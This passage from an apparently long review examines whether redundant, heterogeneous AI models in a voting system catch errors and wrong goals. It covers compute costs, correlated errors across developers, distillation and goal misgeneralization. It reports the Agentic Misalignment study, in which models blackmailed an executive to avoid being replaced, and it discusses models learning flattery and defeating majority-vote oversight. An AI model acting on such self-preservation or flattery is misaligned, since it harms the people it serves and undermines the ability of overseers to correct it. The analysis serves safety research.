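Judges can require much less computation than redundant executors. Adding three 8-billion-parameter judges to a 70-billion-parameter model increases computation by only about a third, whereas running three of the 70-billion-parameter models as executors would triple it. The saving is smaller when the model being checked is small. In the HeteroGuard tests, each trio of judges had 18 to 25 billion parameters in total, two to three times as many as the 9-billion-parameter models they checked.

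Running the judges in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation. If they take 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 seconds, the user waits an extra 0.5 seconds, but the operator still pays for one second of computing and needs enough hardware to run all three at once.

Chen and colleagues say that their committee has roughly a tenth of the active parameters of the Qwen3-235B reference judge. That ratio is about right for memory, because the operator has to store all 235 billion parameters. But Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of them to process each piece of text, about as many as three small judges use together, so the committee saves little computation.

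Neither team tested the obvious alternative of using the same amount of computation on one stronger model. The Fudan team's only single-model baseline was Llama-Guard, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters that needs about a third of a trio's computation. It did worse than the typical mixed trio on the GLM models. On Qwen3-14B it had higher precision than the typical mixed trio (30.6% against 23.1%) and fewer than half as many false positives, but lower recall (36.0% against 49.5%). Qwen3-235B needs about as much computation as a trio, but the team could not use it as a baseline because they had used its labels as the correct answers.

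In the image test shown in the first table, Wu's group compared its three ResNet18 models with one ResNet18 and with other sets of three models. A fair comparison would have included a single larger network trained on altered images, a common defence known as adversarial training, because three ResNet18 models need more computation than one ResNet50, a deeper network of the same type. Without that comparison, the experiments show that three models can be better than one of the same size, but not that redundancy is the best use of the extra computation.

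Keeping the models different also takes extra work and memory. If a country introduces a new road sign, engineers have to retrain every executor and then remeasure how often the executors fail together. Replacing executors while the system runs requires spares. Keeping all six HeteroGuard judges ready would mean holding about 43 billion parameters in memory, although only three judges vote at a time.

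Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this overhead. *Output difference feedback and system benefit control based dynamic heterogeneous redundancy architecture*, published in 2025, proposes an arbiter that learns from differences between outputs and a scheduler that weighs the benefit to the system. It reports lower rates of successful attacks and failures. Better scheduling can avoid unnecessary replacements, but several models still have to process every query.

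In *DeepDyve*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) use a small network to check a large one. They report removing 90% of the risk for about 10% more computation. Their method protects against attackers who plant faults in the large network's calculations. Those faults don't affect the small network, but an adversarial example reaches both networks and may fool both.

*Two is Better than One* (2025) describes an ensemble that adds models only when an input seems to need them. If such a system relies on the first model's confidence to decide when to add more, an attacker who makes that model confidently wrong can keep the others from running. The ensemble also builds all its members from a single base model, which saves memory but increases the chance that they share flaws.

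## Whether separately built models share errors and goals

Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and this overlap tends to be greatest among the most accurate models. Mixing models still helps, but their developers and architectures are poor predictors of how much it helps. There is much less evidence about whether models share goals.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

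In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. The designer of a DHR system needs a similar measure, because wrong answers can win a vote only if they match.

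On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But an arbiter counts matching votes the same way whatever caused the match.

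*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but it used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even closer match among fifteen models. When several of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model answered 98.4% of them correctly. Wu's group expects attacks to push different models towards different errors, which may be true even though these models shared errors on ordinary hard questions.

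Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for questions that every model gets wrong. All 67 models tested, from 21 developers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model was always right when the models could choose from a list of options, but every model was wrong on 10 questions when they had to write their own answers. Luck probably explains part of the difference, because when dozens of models guess among a few options, at least one will often be right.

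These counts are small, and when all the models are wrong, they may still give different answers, which an arbiter can detect. But an arbiter that chooses among the executors' answers cannot return a correct answer if none of them gave one.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

A common origin explains only part of the overlap in models' errors. On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a developer raises a pair's rate of matching errors by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raises it by about 8. For pairs of average accuracy that shared neither, errors still matched about 40% of the time, three times the rate of random choice.

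Accuracy mattered more on HELM. According to the group's regression, two models from different developers choose the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% if both are one below.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so they calculated how much more often models agreed than independent models with the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

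Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and switching from the usual transformer architecture to one called Mamba did not seem to be enough to avoid it. Goel and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

The effect of training method is also uncertain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained three small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so this kind of training does not by itself make small models share errors.

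None of these studies isolates the effect of shared training data, because most developers do not publish theirs. Shared data is a plausible cause of shared errors, since developers draw on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites this overlap, along with common base models and benchmarks, as a reason to measure independence instead of inferring it from developers' names. Those names can mislead, as in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), where a judge from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes.

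### Newer models

Hossain and colleagues also tested some of the strongest models of 2026 as judges. Each judge chose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The group counted a choice as an error if it differed from the reference label.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
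| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| All six strong models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Voting therefore raised accuracy only about one percentage point above their average.

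Faulty labels may explain part of this, because a wrong label can make all three judges appear wrong at once. If nearly 5% of the labels were wrong, that alone could produce a correlation of 0.56 between judges whose real errors were independent.

The strong and small models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding the five small judges to the six strong ones raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together did better without them. On 300 comparisons from another data set, the mixed group of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the group of three. These results give some support to Wu's preference for variety, but adding weaker models for variety can reduce accuracy.

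*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a modern counterpart to Knight and Leveson's experiment, also found that variety helped. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, but less than 30% when one model had written all three.

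### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models also tend to give similar answers when a question has no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 open-ended questions 50 times each and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In the main comparison of 25 models, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, built in different countries, reached 81% and used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little real diversity if their training overlaps.

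Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that similarity scores exaggerate how alike the models' answers are. Answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some resemblance remains, but without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether it is unusual.

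Neither group measured errors. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, which is unoriginal but not wrong. In a DHR system that writes text, similar wording could make correct answers easier to compare. Similarity becomes a security problem only if the models also make the same mistakes.

### Distillation as a hidden common source

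Developers can train a model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model can learn mistakes in those outputs. Two models distilled from the same source may therefore share errors even if different companies built them with different architectures.

The designer of a DHR system may be unable to see such a link. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two models and did not establish the cause.

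In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). They list Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 among the sources for both DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models. If the agencies are right, a system that combines DeepSeek, Moonshot and Claude models has less variety than having three developers would suggest.

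Some details are doubtful, because the agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, among its sources. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) had reported in July 2026 that researchers saw a lack of evidence for similar claims about Moonshot.

China rejected the accusations. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said distillation was a common, neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that some American companies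 had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

The two governments disagree about whether the Chinese companies did anything wrong. For a DHR system, the important question is how common distillation is, and the ministry's defence suggests that it is common in both countries. A designer can leave out models from a related family, as the HeteroGuard team did with DeepSeek, only if the designer knows they are related.

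Research on how one model can pass traits to another favours heterogeneity. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also developed a stronger preference for owls, although the lists contained only numbers. Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same base model.

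Executors with different base models should therefore be less likely to pick up hidden traits from one another. But a student can still learn mistakes that are visible in a teacher's answers, whatever its base model.

### Learning the wrong goal

A model can also act skilfully while pursuing a goal nobody intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration, using an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

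Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the agent the same rewards throughout training, so nothing in its experience indicated which goal its designers wanted.

Suppose three teams build agents with different architectures but train them all on those levels, and each agent learns to run to the right. A DHR system then uses the three agents on a level where the coin is halfway along. All three run past it, and the arbiter raises no alarm because they all agree.

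If one of the three agents has learned to collect the coin, the other two outvote it, and the scheduler removes the only agent with the intended goal. Replacements don't help if they learned from the same levels.

### Harmful behaviour in models from several developers

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study published by the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 language models from several developers for harmful behaviour. In one invented scenario, a model managing a company's email discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

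A majority vote could make this worse. If Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 each chose independently at these rates, at least two of them would choose blackmail about 98% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever most of the models tend to do, so it doesn't protect against bad behavior when each model usually behaves badly, even if the models are fully independent.

However, the scenario was highly artificial. The researchers left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and the affair was an obvious hint to use blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the scenario was real, but in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the scenario was a test. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such behaviour in real use.

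Models that react alike to one contrived situation may still have different goals. Some also resorted to blackmail much less often than others. In an adapted version of the scenario, OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of trials and its o4-mini in 1%, so a committee with two such models would usually have rejected blackmail. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

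### What Wu's theory says about goals

Wu's theory allows that models could have the wrong values but includes no specific way to detect such values. In 2024, Wu's group listed a mismatch between a model's ethical standards and people's as one of deep learning's inherent flaws, but its experiments tested defences against attacks, not against wrong values. The group also excluded legality from its definition of endogenous security, arguing that laws come from human morality, which is external to the model. By that reasoning, a mismatch with human ethics would be external too.

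Huang, Zheng and Shang (2023) apply the same theory in *On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* and also describe the flaws of AI models as openings for attackers. They argue that AI systems must withstand both random and deliberate disturbances. But a wrong goal affects what a model does even without a disturbance, when everything is working normally.

Wu's more recent view is that most AI problems are internal failures, a category that can more easily include wrong goals. But DHR still detects failures by comparing executors with one another, and that comparison contains no information about what people want.

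### Using disagreement to expose an ambiguous goal

Supporters of DHR could reply that models with the same behavior in training may behave differently in a new situation. If one CoinRun agent stops at the coin and another runs past it, the designers can see that the training levels left the goal unclear.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested a related idea on image classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. If every water bird in the training pictures is on water and every land bird is on land, a classifier can get every training picture right by looking at either the bird or the background. The group trained a network with several outputs that all had to fit the labelled training pictures but disagree on unlabelled pictures from a new setting. One output might learn to recognize birds and another backgrounds, and the two would disagree on a picture of a duck in a field. The researchers then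 used labels for a few of the new pictures to choose which output to keep.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues applied similar reasoning to CoinRun itself in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023). They report that their agent learned to pursue the moved coin without any new rewards in the changed levels.

Both methods push a system to consider different interpretations of its training. Ordinary training does not, so separately built models may all learn the same easy rule, such as running to the right, even if their architectures differ.

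How a system handles disagreement also matters. Lee, Yao and Finn used new labels to decide which interpretation was right, whereas a majority vote would choose the more common one. If a DHR system sent disagreements to a person instead of immediately replacing the executor in the minority, it could expose unclear goals, and the designers could then correct the training. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

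All of this holds only if the intended goal is one of those that fit the training. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers consistently prefer flattery to accuracy. A model that learns to be accurate will score worse than one that learns to flatter, so further training will push it towards flattery. If three companies use raters with this preference, their models may all flatter users in new situations too, and the arbiter will detect no disagreement.
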